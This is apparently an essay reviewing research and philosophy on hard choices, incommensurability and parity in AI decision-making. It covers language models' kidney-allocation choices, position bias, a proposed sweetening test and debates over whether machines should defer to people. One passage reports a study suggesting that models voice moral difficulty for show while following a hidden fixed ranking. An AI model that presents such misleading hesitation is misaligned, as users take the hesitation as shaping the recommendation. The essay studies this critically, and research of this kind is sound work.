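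The "better in every respect" model is close to the two-number rule in the first section. It was the best fit for none of the participants, so they don't seem to refuse trade-offs altogether. But the other four models give each patient a single overall score, so the experiment wasn't designed to detect parity. McElfresh and colleagues connect the "too close" model with Chang's phrase "the possibility of parity", but Chang's examples are options that differ greatly in kind, not options that are hard to tell apart.

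### Models with the same option

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put 14 of these kidney questions to models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1, 60 times each. When the models could choose the coin, they rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did.

The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models never flipped a coin at either the lowest or the highest temperature tested. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always flipped one at the highest temperature, but at that setting they often produced gibberish.

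Dickerson and colleagues then replaced the coin with four other options: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare. None of these options describes a hard choice. "Too similar" suggests a near tie, "more information" suggests ignorance, and the other two concern what the patients deserve. A model would have had no suitable answer if it judged that neither patient had the better claim but that their claims weren't equal either.

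Without the coin-flip option, 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6.3 per cent of each model's answers. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that models don't reflect the variety of human judgement. That is fair, but it doesn't show that a model is more decisive than a person, because the human figure comes from many people and each model's figure comes from asking the same model repeatedly. One person asked 60 times might answer just as consistently.

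The models may also have been decisive because they followed strict priorities. In another experiment, Dickerson and colleagues combined two ages, two drinking habits and two states of health into eight patients, which makes 28 pairs. The DeepSeek models consistently favoured the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always put light drinkers ahead of heavy ones. A model that follows such a rule never faces a hard choice between age and drinking. But the rules weren't stable, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first when each question came in a new conversation instead of following the earlier ones.

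In fresh conversations, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose young light drinkers over everyone else and never chose old heavy drinkers over anyone else. But when age and drinking favored different patients, as with a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same state of health, they chose whichever patient the prompt called Patient A.

Either a preferential gap or an exact tie would produce this pattern in a model that picks the first option when it has no preference. A sweetening could distinguish the two, and some of the 28 pairs already include one, because the old light drinker is healthy and the young heavy drinker has skin cancer in remission. If the models still choose whoever comes first in these pairs, but choose a healthy patient over an otherwise identical one with cancer, they weren't treating the original pair as an exact tie. If they switch to the healthy patient,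 we learn less, because good health may be a large enough improvement to decide the choice whether the original pair was a tie or a gap.

Fine-tuning can also teach models to choose a coin flip. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 answers from McElfresh and colleagues' second experiment. None of the four had chosen the coin flip before, but afterwards they chose it often. Their accuracy at predicting which of the three answers a person would give also rose, from 41–46 per cent to 56–66 per cent.

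More than 60 per cent of the models' coin flips came on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the training examples didn't identify who had answered, and people disagree about when to flip. A small neural network fitted to one person's answers at a time reached 76 per cent accuracy, compared with 67 per cent for one fitted to everybody's. Because the models learned to imitate people's coin flips, their own flips are not evidence that they have preferential gaps.

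### When the coin is the verdict

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a later study, found almost the opposite. It tested 12 newer and older models, some both with and without reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In its scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of drinking, drug use or smoking that may have contributed to the illness. Among people, 67.6 per cent gave the kidney to the other patient, 3.2 per cent gave it to the patient with this history, and the rest decided at random.

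Most of the model configurations chose to decide at random in nearly every answer. Reasoning models gave the kidney to the patient without the history only 9.4 per cent of the time, compared with 24.7 per cent for the other models. Changing the random option to "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" made no real difference, so the wording doesn't explain the contrast with the earlier study. Hosseini and colleagues point instead to the scenario, in which the patients differ only in their past behaviour, a difference the models do not act on.

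The models rated it unfair to allocate the kidney on the basis of behaviour, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale where people averaged 3.9, so their choosing at random wasn't indecision. Some models also wrote out their reasoning before answering. When one of these held the patient highly responsible but still chose at random, it usually acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness.

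Such a model may treat the patients' claims as exactly equal, or it may treat a lottery as the fairest way to choose between them. Suppose the kidney would last one patient a month longer. If the claims were otherwise equal and the extra month counts, that month should decide the matter. But someone who wants both patients to have an equal chance may still hold the lottery, even if she would give the kidney to the patient who gains the month when a lottery is impossible. She is insensitive to the sweetening because she prefers the lottery to choosing either patient directly, and she may have no preferential gap between the patients.

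A coin-flip option therefore adds a third way of treating the patients, which has its own moral appeal. Asking a model whether either of two options is better, and separately what should be done, is a better way to find out whether it ranks them.

### A rule that nobody stated

Models also tend to rank options when they don't have enough information to do so. Suppose a woman prefers pizza to sushi, sushi to pasta, and pasta to soup. We can't tell from this whether she prefers a meal of pizza and soup or one of sushi and pasta, because the first contains both her favourite dish and her least favourite.

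Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B questions like this about lists of 50 items. They call two bundles incomparable if there is no way to pair off the items so that one bundle's item is at least as good in every pair. Depending on the model and the kind of list, the models answered "can't decide" 0 to 20 per cent of the time and chose the bundle with the single best item 80 to 100 per cent of the time.

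The models followed this rule even when the chosen bundle had one item and the other had about 20. They identified it as an assumption in at most 17 per cent of answers. But they were almost always right when one bundle was better item by item.

Turning the lists into a story about someone choosing a meal didn't help. GPT-5.2 never recognised that the question had no answer, and GPT-OSS did so only 2 per cent of the time. Both did better when the question concerned an item that wasn't on the list, noticing this 33 to 53 per cent of the time.

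An option to answer "not enough information" can create false indecision as well as reveal real indecision. In another task, models read a set of comparisons among 100 items and had to work out whether a chain of these comparisons connected two particular items. When no chain existed, Claude was correct in at most 13 per cent of its free-form answers, but in all of its answers to a multiple-choice version that included the option. When a long chain did exist, the option cut Claude's accuracy from 100 to 33 per cent. Gemini improved when no chain existed, without getting worse when a long one did.

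The two meals aren't incommensurable in the relevant sense, because the woman may have a firm preference between sushi and pasta that we could discover by asking her. A hard choice between the hospital's programmes, by contrast, is supposed to remain hard even when we know all the relevant facts. If a model refuses to answer, or the researchers discard its answer, we can't tell which of these situations it is in.

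The study still bears on moral choices, because models may fill gaps among values in the same way. A model might always choose the younger patient because it has adopted one of several reasonable rules. Its consistency would then be poor evidence that one patient has the better claim. Such a rule can also make a model ignore sweetenings. If a meal is judged only by its best dish, for example, adding cheap dishes makes no difference. But a model following such a rule keeps choosing the same option, whereas a model that picks at random across a preferential gap keeps splitting its choices evenly.

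### How close existing experiments come

Messerli and Reuter's experiment, mentioned in the first section, suggests that many people make the judgements that the small-improvement argument depends on. But people can miss a small improvement when the options differ in kind, as the prison inmates did with rectangles of different shapes.

Parts of a small-improvement test already exist for models. GPT-4o's choices between a car and three sums of money, described in the previous section, are one example, though the sums are very far apart. The kidney study contains another partial test. It compares an 18-year-old who doesn't drink and has no dependents with each of two patients who have two dependents. One is 55 and has two drinks a day, and the other is 32 and doesn't drink.

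In forced choices, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 55-year-old over the 18-year-old 7 per cent of the time and the 32-year-old 97 per cent of the time. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 0 and 35 per cent, and for GPT-4o they were 2 and 0 per cent. So a large improvement can reverse one model's choice and leave another's unchanged. But none of these models was evenly split to begin with, and the study tested no intermediate improvements, so the results don't show whether any of them has a preferential gap.

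Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, come closer in method. They had 12 models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk, and required single-token answers. The models almost always rejected an investment with a lower return and a higher risk, so their choices were sensitive to plain improvements. Their choices also shifted smoothly as the returns and risks changed.

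Moving an investment to another position in the list could change how strongly a model favoured it, but it changed the final choice only when the options were nearly balanced. We should expect position to affect the final choice especially in hard moral cases. The smooth response doesn't rule out preferential gaps, because a choice probability that stays at one half over a range is also smooth.

### A test that would decide

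A better test could use the hospital's choice, with programme A treating 1,000 extra patients a year. The researcher first adjusts the numbers until the model shows no clear preference between A and B, then improves A by 10 patients, by 100 and finally by 9,000. She should improve B in the same way, because a preferential gap should persist after a small sweetening of either option.

Every pair should appear in both orders and in several wordings, each time in a fresh conversation. Any change to a prompt can shift a model's probabilities slightly, so some versions should replace the extra patients with an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the new entrance. The sweetener should count as having an effect only if it shifts the probabilities more than the irrelevant detail does. Other versions could make the improvement hard to miss by mentioning that an earlier plan for A would have treated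 10 fewer patients.

The researcher would first ask the model for a judgement. The model could answer that programme A is better, that programme B is better, that they are exactly equally good, that neither is better and they are not equally good, or that it needs more facts. The third answer includes "exactly" because people often call things equal when they are only close. The researcher would then ask the model, in a separate conversation, to choose one programme, and it would have to name one.

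She would also need a factual control. For example, the model could judge, without calculating, which of two warehouses with different shapes has more floor space. Either one is larger or they are equal, so "neither is larger and they are not equal" is always wrong. If a model gives that answer about warehouses as often as it gives the matching answer about hospitals, it is probably using the answer to avoid hard questions.

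The table shows invented results for the forced choices. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that select the first programme named in the column heading, when the prompt lists it first and when it lists it second.

| Explanation | A or B | A with 10 more patients, or B | A with 100 more, or B | A with 9,000 more, or B | A with 10 more, or A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential gap, picking at random | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 98 / 98 | 98 / 98 |
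| Preferential gap, taking the first option | 95 / 5 | 95 / 5 | 95 / 5 | 98 / 98 | 98 / 98 |
| Indifference | 50 / 50 | 98 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 98 / 98 |
| A true ranking that is hard to see | 50 / 50 | 51 / 51 | 58 / 58 | 98 / 98 | 98 / 98 |
| Position bias everywhere | 95 / 5 | 95 / 5 | 95 / 5 | 95 / 5 | 95 / 5 |
| Indifference, but inattention to small changes | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 98 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 50 / 50 |

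All six explanations predict an even split between A and B once we average the two orders. An indifferent model chooses A with 10 more patients over B as soon as it notices the difference. An inattentive model can look like one with a preferential gap, but it also fails to choose A with 10 more patients over A itself. Position bias affects that last comparison too, but a model that uses position only to settle hard choices gets it right.

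But averaging the two orders can hide a response to the sweetener. Suppose a model with a strong position bias chooses A over B 95 per cent of the time when A comes first and 5 per cent when it comes second. After sweetening, the figures are 97 and 20 per cent. The average rises only from 50 to 58.5 per cent.

A better method uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. If *v* is the pull of A's merits and *b* is the pull of the first position, then:

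log-odds with A first = *v* + *b*

log-odds with A second = *v* − *b*

Adding the two equations and halving the result gives *v*. Before the sweetening, the log-odds are about 2.94 and −2.94, so *v* is 0. Afterwards they are about 3.48 and −1.39, so *v* is about 1.05. If position had no effect, the model would then choose A roughly 74 per cent of the time. The method assumes that position adds the same amount in both orders, which the researcher could check by comparing two identical programmes.

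The hardest explanation to exclude is that the options have a true ranking, which the model detects only weakly. A researcher would need about 1,600 sampled answers for each comparison to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 55 per cent in how often the model chooses the improved option. Detecting a rise to 51 per cent would take about 39,000. With an open model, she can read the probabilities directly, but irrelevant details might also move them by a percentage point. A gradual rise would also fit a model that draws a new permissible ranking for each answer.

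The separate judgements would help here. A model with a preferential gap should answer that neither programme is better and that they aren't equal, and keep giving that answer until the improvement to A is large. It should also answer that A with 10 more patients is better than A. If it gives this last answer but rates both A and the improved A exactly equal to B, its answers contradict each other.

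### Whether behaviour can ever be enough

Kangyu Wang (*AI Agents and Hard Choices*) objects that behaviour alone can never distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. This is true of a choice between A and B, however many times it is repeated.

Equality is a less convincing explanation of a model's indecision once the test includes sweetenings, which should break an exact tie. If the model chooses A with 10 more patients over A, a defender of equality can't simply reply that it ignores small differences. They have to explain why it would ignore the same 10 patients when the alternative is B.

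Uncertainty is harder to rule out. If an uncertain model chooses by expected value, a sweetening should decide its choice. But as the earlier discussion of ignorance allowed, a model whose probabilities are too rough to give an exact expected value may stay undecided.

One more question could close most of that loophole. The researcher could offer to reveal which programme is better, in exchange for helping slightly fewer patients. If a model assigns each programme an even chance of being better by 1,000 units of value, learning the answer before choosing is worth 500 units on average, so the model should accept even a large sacrifice for it. A model with rough probabilities should usually accept the offer too. But if a model judges that all the facts are in and that neither programme is better, it has no reason to accept. Some models may accept any offer of advice, useful or not, so the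 researcher should make the same offer about two identical programmes, where the advice is worthless, and about the warehouses, where it is useful.

The test can make some explanations much less plausible than others, but it can't rule out that the model detects a tiny difference between the options, or that it has learned to talk like a philosopher who believes in parity. The fine-tuned kidney models show that the second worry is reasonable. The same difficulty arises when inferring any preference from behaviour, including a firm preference for A over B.

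Wang's objection is strongest against using a model's choices to conclude how the programmes actually compare. Even a model that passed every part of this test would have shown only that it treats them as incommensurable. Broome could say that the gap in its ranking reflects a vague word, Chang could say that the programmes are on a par, and a defender of trichotomy could say that the model has missed a true ranking. Neither the model's choices nor a poll of hospital boards could settle which of them is right.

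## Whether machines can recognise a hard choice, and what they should then do

Suppose the hospital's board hands its decision to a machine. If neither programme is better, the machine can still name one, and the board may conclude that the named programme is better. Some philosophers doubt that a machine could recognise that neither is. Others think it could, but disagree about whether it should then stop instead of choosing.

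### Goodman's limit

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that parity, Chang's fourth relation, limits what AI can do. Machine learning needs an *objective function*, a formula that turns results into a single number for the system to raise or lower. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so no pair of numbers can represent how two options on a par compare.

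Goodman uses Chang's view to argue against the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to learn what people value by watching what they choose. If Chang is right that people create some of their reasons by committing to an option, then before committing they have no complete set of values for a machine to discover.

Goodman's main example is hiring software. Designers who want it to treat men and women fairly can choose from more than 20 definitions of fairness. One requires the same rate of errors for both groups, and another requires the same chance of a recommendation. Researchers have proved that several attractive conditions can't generally all be met at once. Goodman concludes that the definitions are on a par, so a person must commit to one, and that delegating such a choice to AI would be "unconscionable".

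But incompatible aims aren't always on a par. Saving a thousand lives may be incompatible with shortening a bus ride, but the choice is easy. One definition of fairness may be the best for hiring, and Goodman doesn't show otherwise.

Goodman's argument about numbers has a gap too, because it works only against a system that gives every option a number and picks the highest. The objective function scores a system's results during training, but the system need not score the options it later compares. For example, a program that sorts pairs of job candidates could have "on a par" as one of its labels, and its designers could still train it by counting its errors. Cullen and colleagues used a numerical reward to train models to choose as if they had preferential gaps.

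### Optimisers and the ensemble remedy

Many systems choose by adding up weighted scores. Wang describes self-driving cars that score each possible path this way, on safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well, and nobody claims that the weights express the correct value of safety. Because every path gets a total, the car can only rank one path above another or rank them equal.

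The usual alternative is to list the options that no other option beats on every count. Researchers studying liver transplants in the United States simulated hundreds of allocation rules and picked out those that couldn't be improved on one aim, such as reducing deaths, without doing worse on another, such as equal access between regions. They left the choice among these rules to policymakers. Such a list is useful, but like the two-number rule in the first section, it doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones or from exact ties. Wang calls this failure the *Identification Problem*.

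Wang's remedy uses several reward models with slightly different weights, and the system reports a preference only if they all agree. Each model acts as one of Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible rankings. For example, four models whose weights on benefit run from 0.40 to 0.60 would disagree about the hospital's programmes both before and after a small sweetening, so the system would report a hard choice each time.

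Which choices count as hard then depends on which weights the designers include. A deeper difficulty is that the ensemble can't on its own distinguish incommensurability from ignorance, which is Wang's reason for rejecting measures of a model's uncertainty. Wang contrasts the method with *robust optimisation*, in which engineers assume that one set of weights is correct but don't know which. Yet four guesses at the correct weights would produce exactly the same disagreement as four permissible weightings. The disagreement shows incommensurability only if the designers already know that all four weightings are permissible, in which case the designers have recognised the hard choice themselves. A board would still be better off with the warning than with a false verdict.

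In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren expect that, because parity isn't transitive, programmers would have to label pairs of options one by one, which would make the training data enormously complex. The ensemble of reward models avoids this problem because it needs only the options' scores and a range of weights.

### Stopping for a commitment

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will increasingly choose for people, and wants designers to make them recognise parity. She says a machine that finds it should "halt its processing and await human input". She thinks the machine needs to distinguish parity from uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness because in those cases the relation between the options always permits a coin toss, whereas parity never does.

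The claim about uncertainty is too strong. A doctor who is 90 per cent sure which of two drugs is right shouldn't toss a coin between them. The claim about parity persuades only people who already accept Chang's view of it. Boot, for example, thinks a chooser is in the same position whether options are on a par or incomparable.

Chang's other reason for stopping is that even if a machine could predict what a person would commit to, the prediction couldn't replace the commitment. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises a 2025 talk in which Chang argued that committing to an option is what gives the person most reason to choose it. If the machine acts on its prediction and nobody ever commits, its values will diverge from the person's.

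*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes Chang's attempt to build such systems with money from the UK's national research funder. Her team includes the roboticist Nick Hawes and the logician Kit Fine. One tool would help with recruitment. When two candidates are on a par, it would ask the hiring committee which values matter most in this case, and the answer would also change how the algorithm works afterwards. The team is also prototyping an app, based on a language model, that asks whether a personal choice is hard, goes through the values at stake and invites the user to commit. The project was to last a year and use simplified "toy" models. The faculty's account gives the project's aims but no test results, so it isn't evidence that a machine can detect parity reliably.

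Wang objects that Chang and Goodman don't say which kinds of AI they mean, and that Goodman, who wrote before ChatGPT, considers only two kinds of machine learning. They define hard choices in terms of reasons, although Wang thinks no existing AI responds to reasons. Wang also says they don't explain why a machine must recognise hard choices, when people have relied for decades on ordinary software that can't. Wang's complaint that they offer nothing constructive is unfair to Chang now that her team is building prototypes.

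The most practical objection to having machines defer hard choices to people is the delay. A car that hands control to its passenger at every hard choice is dangerous, and a trading program that waits for a person is useless. Chang answers this in her chapter by distinguishing what the relation between the options permits from what other considerations, such as saving time, permit. Saving time gives a car with half a second to decide an excellent reason to pick.

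People can also commit to a rule in advance. Under the liver schemes, policymakers choose the rule and a computer then immediately ranks the patients for each organ. Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that such commitments are enough. If designers tell a robot always to choose P over R, it no longer treats that choice as hard, but it may then have to choose between P and a slightly improved R, which the instruction doesn't cover. They're right that no list of instructions will cover everything, but a hospital has the same problem with its human staff, and it still writes policies and revises them when a new case turns up.

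### Whether a machine could settle the choice itself

Wang argues that even after a machine has correctly found that neither programme is better, it faces a *Resolution Problem*. Resolving a hard choice, in Wang's sense, means forming a preference by deliberating and changing what one cares about in the process. Sartre's student would remake himself if he deliberated and decided to join the Free French, but not if he tossed a coin. Wang knows of no technology that lets a machine revise its objectives in this way. Some systems adjust their own reward models, but under higher-level rules that people wrote for their own purposes.

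Laitinen and Sahlgren give a different reason. Other people have to respect a person's promises and commitments because she has authority over her own life. A robot has no such authority, so nobody has a reason to favour an option just because a robot selected it.

It isn't clear that we should solve this problem. A machine that could revise its own priorities would be harder to predict and might revise them for the worse. Wang mentions that solving it might make machines more accountable, since a machine that picks at random is less answerable for the result, but this matters only if it makes sense to hold machines accountable. For the hospital, it matters more that someone the patients can question has made the decision.

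### Language models that say a choice is hard

A chatbot that gets the hospital's figures can reply that the choice is hard and explain why. Wang doesn't count this as recognising a hard choice. On this view, a language model predicts what a decision-maker would write and has no stake in either programme. Its developers already settled the trade-offs among its aims when they combined those aims into a training reward.

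The first point is much weaker once a model acts. If it books a clinic's appointments, it affects the patients whether or not it "really" weighs their interests. The second point assumes that training with a single reward produces a single ranking, and the cycles and reversals in the studies by Wasson and by Chawla and their colleagues suggest that it often doesn't. But a model can lack a stable ranking without recognising that none exists.

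When a model says a choice is hard, the remark is informative only if the model makes it about hard choices and not about easy ones or exact ties. The model's behaviour should also fit the remark. *Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, 2025) tested language models on tragic trade-offs. According to the Ash Center, the Harvard centre behind the study, the models expressed moral difficulty but repeatedly chose the same way, whereas people in earlier research split roughly evenly. The researchers suspect that the models follow a hidden hierarchy of values and that their expressions of difficulty are for show.

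Uniform choices don't prove this, though it may be true. A person can find a choice hard and still settle it by a fixed rule, and an even split among many people can hide firm individual views. The worry about users is sound either way, because someone who reads three paragraphs of hesitation before a recommendation will probably assume that the hesitation influenced it.

Wang accepts that a model could in principle learn to predict which choices people regard as incommensurable, but expects the data to be poor because most people would need some teaching before they could report the difference between incommensurability and equality. A panel of trained experts could label the examples, but it wouldn't represent everyone else.

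### What forced comparisons leave out

The data that developers already use have a related fault. Developers commonly show people two replies, ask which is better, fit a score to each reply and train the model to produce replies with high scores. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models people who must choose between incomparable options as weighing the considerations slightly differently each time, which can make their answers conflict.

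Fitting scores to such answers can produce a preference that the answers do not show. Suppose people choose A+ over A 98 per cent of the time, but split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B. We fit one score to each option from equally many answers for each pair, using the usual formula, in which only the difference between two scores matters. The best fit predicts that people choose A+ over B 67 per cent of the time, and B over A 67 per cent of the time. B scores higher than A because people choose B over A+ half the time, but almost never choose A over A+. A model trained only to maximise the score would then choose B over A every time.

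Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study what happens when one person holds several priorities. They identify two problems, the first of which arises even if she answers every question sincerely. To adapt their example, suppose a hospital has two scanners to place in two districts, North and South. A board member mostly wants neither district to go without, and cares slightly about North because her family lives there. A researcher asks her where the first scanner should go. Her concern for equality favours whichever district won't get the second scanner. The question doesn't mention the second scanner, so that concern favours neither district, and she answers "North" for her family's sake. She answers the same way when the researcher asks about the second scanner.

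A learner would infer from these answers that she wants both scanners in North. If equality has 95 per cent of the weight and family 5 per cent, a plan that shares the scanners scores 0.975 by her own priorities, and the plan the learner recommends scores 0.05. Flanigan and Si prove that more questions of this kind can't reveal the missing priority. Someone who wants a chatbot to treat two political parties alike has the same difficulty if she only judges one reply at a time.

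The second problem is closer to incommensurability. Flanigan and Si keep the evidence for each option separate instead of immediately subtracting one from the other. A person is indifferent when there is little evidence for either option, as when choosing whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich. She is *conflicted* when there is a lot of evidence for both and it nearly balances, as when choosing between her mother and 1,000 strangers. Forcing her to pick one option doesn't reveal which state she is in.

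With equal weights on benefit and fairness, the hospital's programmes A and B each have 2 points of evidence in their favour. Sweetening A to A+ raises its total to 2.2. If a person is conflicted whenever the difference is less than a quarter of the total for both programmes, she remains conflicted until A's benefit score reaches about 12.7. She therefore stays undecided after small sweetenings, although she uses only one set of weights. A defender of trichotomy could say that A+ is better by those weights and that she can't bring herself to act on such a narrow margin.

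Flanigan and Si then simulated people who answer arbitrarily when they are indecisive. Some tossed a coin, some followed their top priority and some favoured whoever most resembled them. The learner's estimates of their weights were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. These errors hardly affected the decisions on average, with a loss of at most 2.6 per cent of what was at stake, but in the worst cases the loss was 17 to 39 per cent.

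Letting simulated people report indecision greatly reduced the learner's loss. At one moderate level of indecision, the average loss after 25 questions was 0.03 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent when the learner discarded indecisive answers. With forced answers it was 1.2 per cent, even when the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as the learner assumed. Asking whether they were conflicted or indifferent barely sped up learning. However, the simulated people reported their states honestly, while real people might say "I can't decide" to save effort.

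Developers who train models on forced choices should therefore add an "undecided" option and keep the responses that choose it. They should also ask some questions about how a model ought to behave across many cases. Both steps are still needed when developers give the model written principles. *The Specification Trap* (2025) correctly objects that telling a model to be helpful and harmless only states the conflict between the two, but developers can also write down what the model should do when these goals conflict.

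### Whether advice helps

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, asks what an AI adviser can contribute when options are on a par. More facts won't help, because by assumption the reasons they supply don't settle the choice. If the person is content to drift into one option, the adviser can pick for her, as a coin toss would. If she wants to commit, it can help her find something to commit to. Someone torn between medicine and philosophy might realise during a conversation with the adviser that she wants to be someone who takes responsibility for others, or she might read that thought in its reply and adopt it.

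An obvious objection is that the model then makes the decision for her. Villiger agrees that this happens if she asks what to do and obeys. But he thinks that if she considers the model's suggestion and endorses it as her own reason, it doesn't matter that the suggestion came from a model, just as it wouldn't matter if it had come from a friend.

He assumes an AI without biases, which makes this too easy. Unlike a friend, who advises a few people, a popular chatbot advises millions. If it raises the same consideration whenever anyone hesitates between medicine and philosophy, many people may commit in the same direction, each believing the decision was entirely their own.

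Villiger also wants AI systems to flag possible cases of parity, since past behaviour won't reveal them. He suggests looking for choices in which the values differ in kind, neither dominates, and several explanations fit the data equally well. These signs are also consistent with ignorance, so a flag should prompt a question to the user and shouldn't count as a finding of parity.

### Four things a model could do

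A model could pick an option arbitrarily, but it must tell the user that it has done so, because the user will otherwise read the pick as a judgement. Picking suits small or urgent choices. Wang thinks a coin toss is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, and Laitinen and Sahlgren think robots might treat hard choices generally as choices between good enough options. In a series of choices, the model should also keep a record of the options it has turned down, to protect against money pumps.

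A model that recognises a hard choice could ask a person to decide. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* (Tech Policy Press) argues that whether to delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on the stakes. The structure does determine whether there is anything for a person to commit to, but the model should use the stakes to decide whether to interrupt them, because someone who has to approve every trivial choice will soon approve without reading. The model also has to ask the right person. A patient can commit to one of two treatments for herself, but a hospital manager who happens to be using the model can't commit the whole district to putting fairness above total benefit.

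When someone else will make the decision, the model can set out the trade-off without choosing an option. For the hospital, it could report that A does more good and B is fairer, that reasonable weightings of the two give different answers, and roughly how much A would have to improve before all of those weightings favoured it. This is more useful than a list of pros and cons because the board learns what would change the answer. If the choice is easy, as between a thousand lives and a bus ride, presenting it this way would wrongly suggest that it is hard.

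Finally, a model could always use the same ranking, even though others are permissible. Two patients with the same needs would then get the same answer whatever the day or the wording of the request, and nobody could get a better result by asking again. This is probably the best policy for allocating organs or steering cars. The drawback is that one weighting of the considerations, which nobody can show to be correct, governs every case. People with the authority to choose that weighting should therefore do so openly, and the model shouldn't call the top-ranked option better when it only ranks higher under the weighting they chose.
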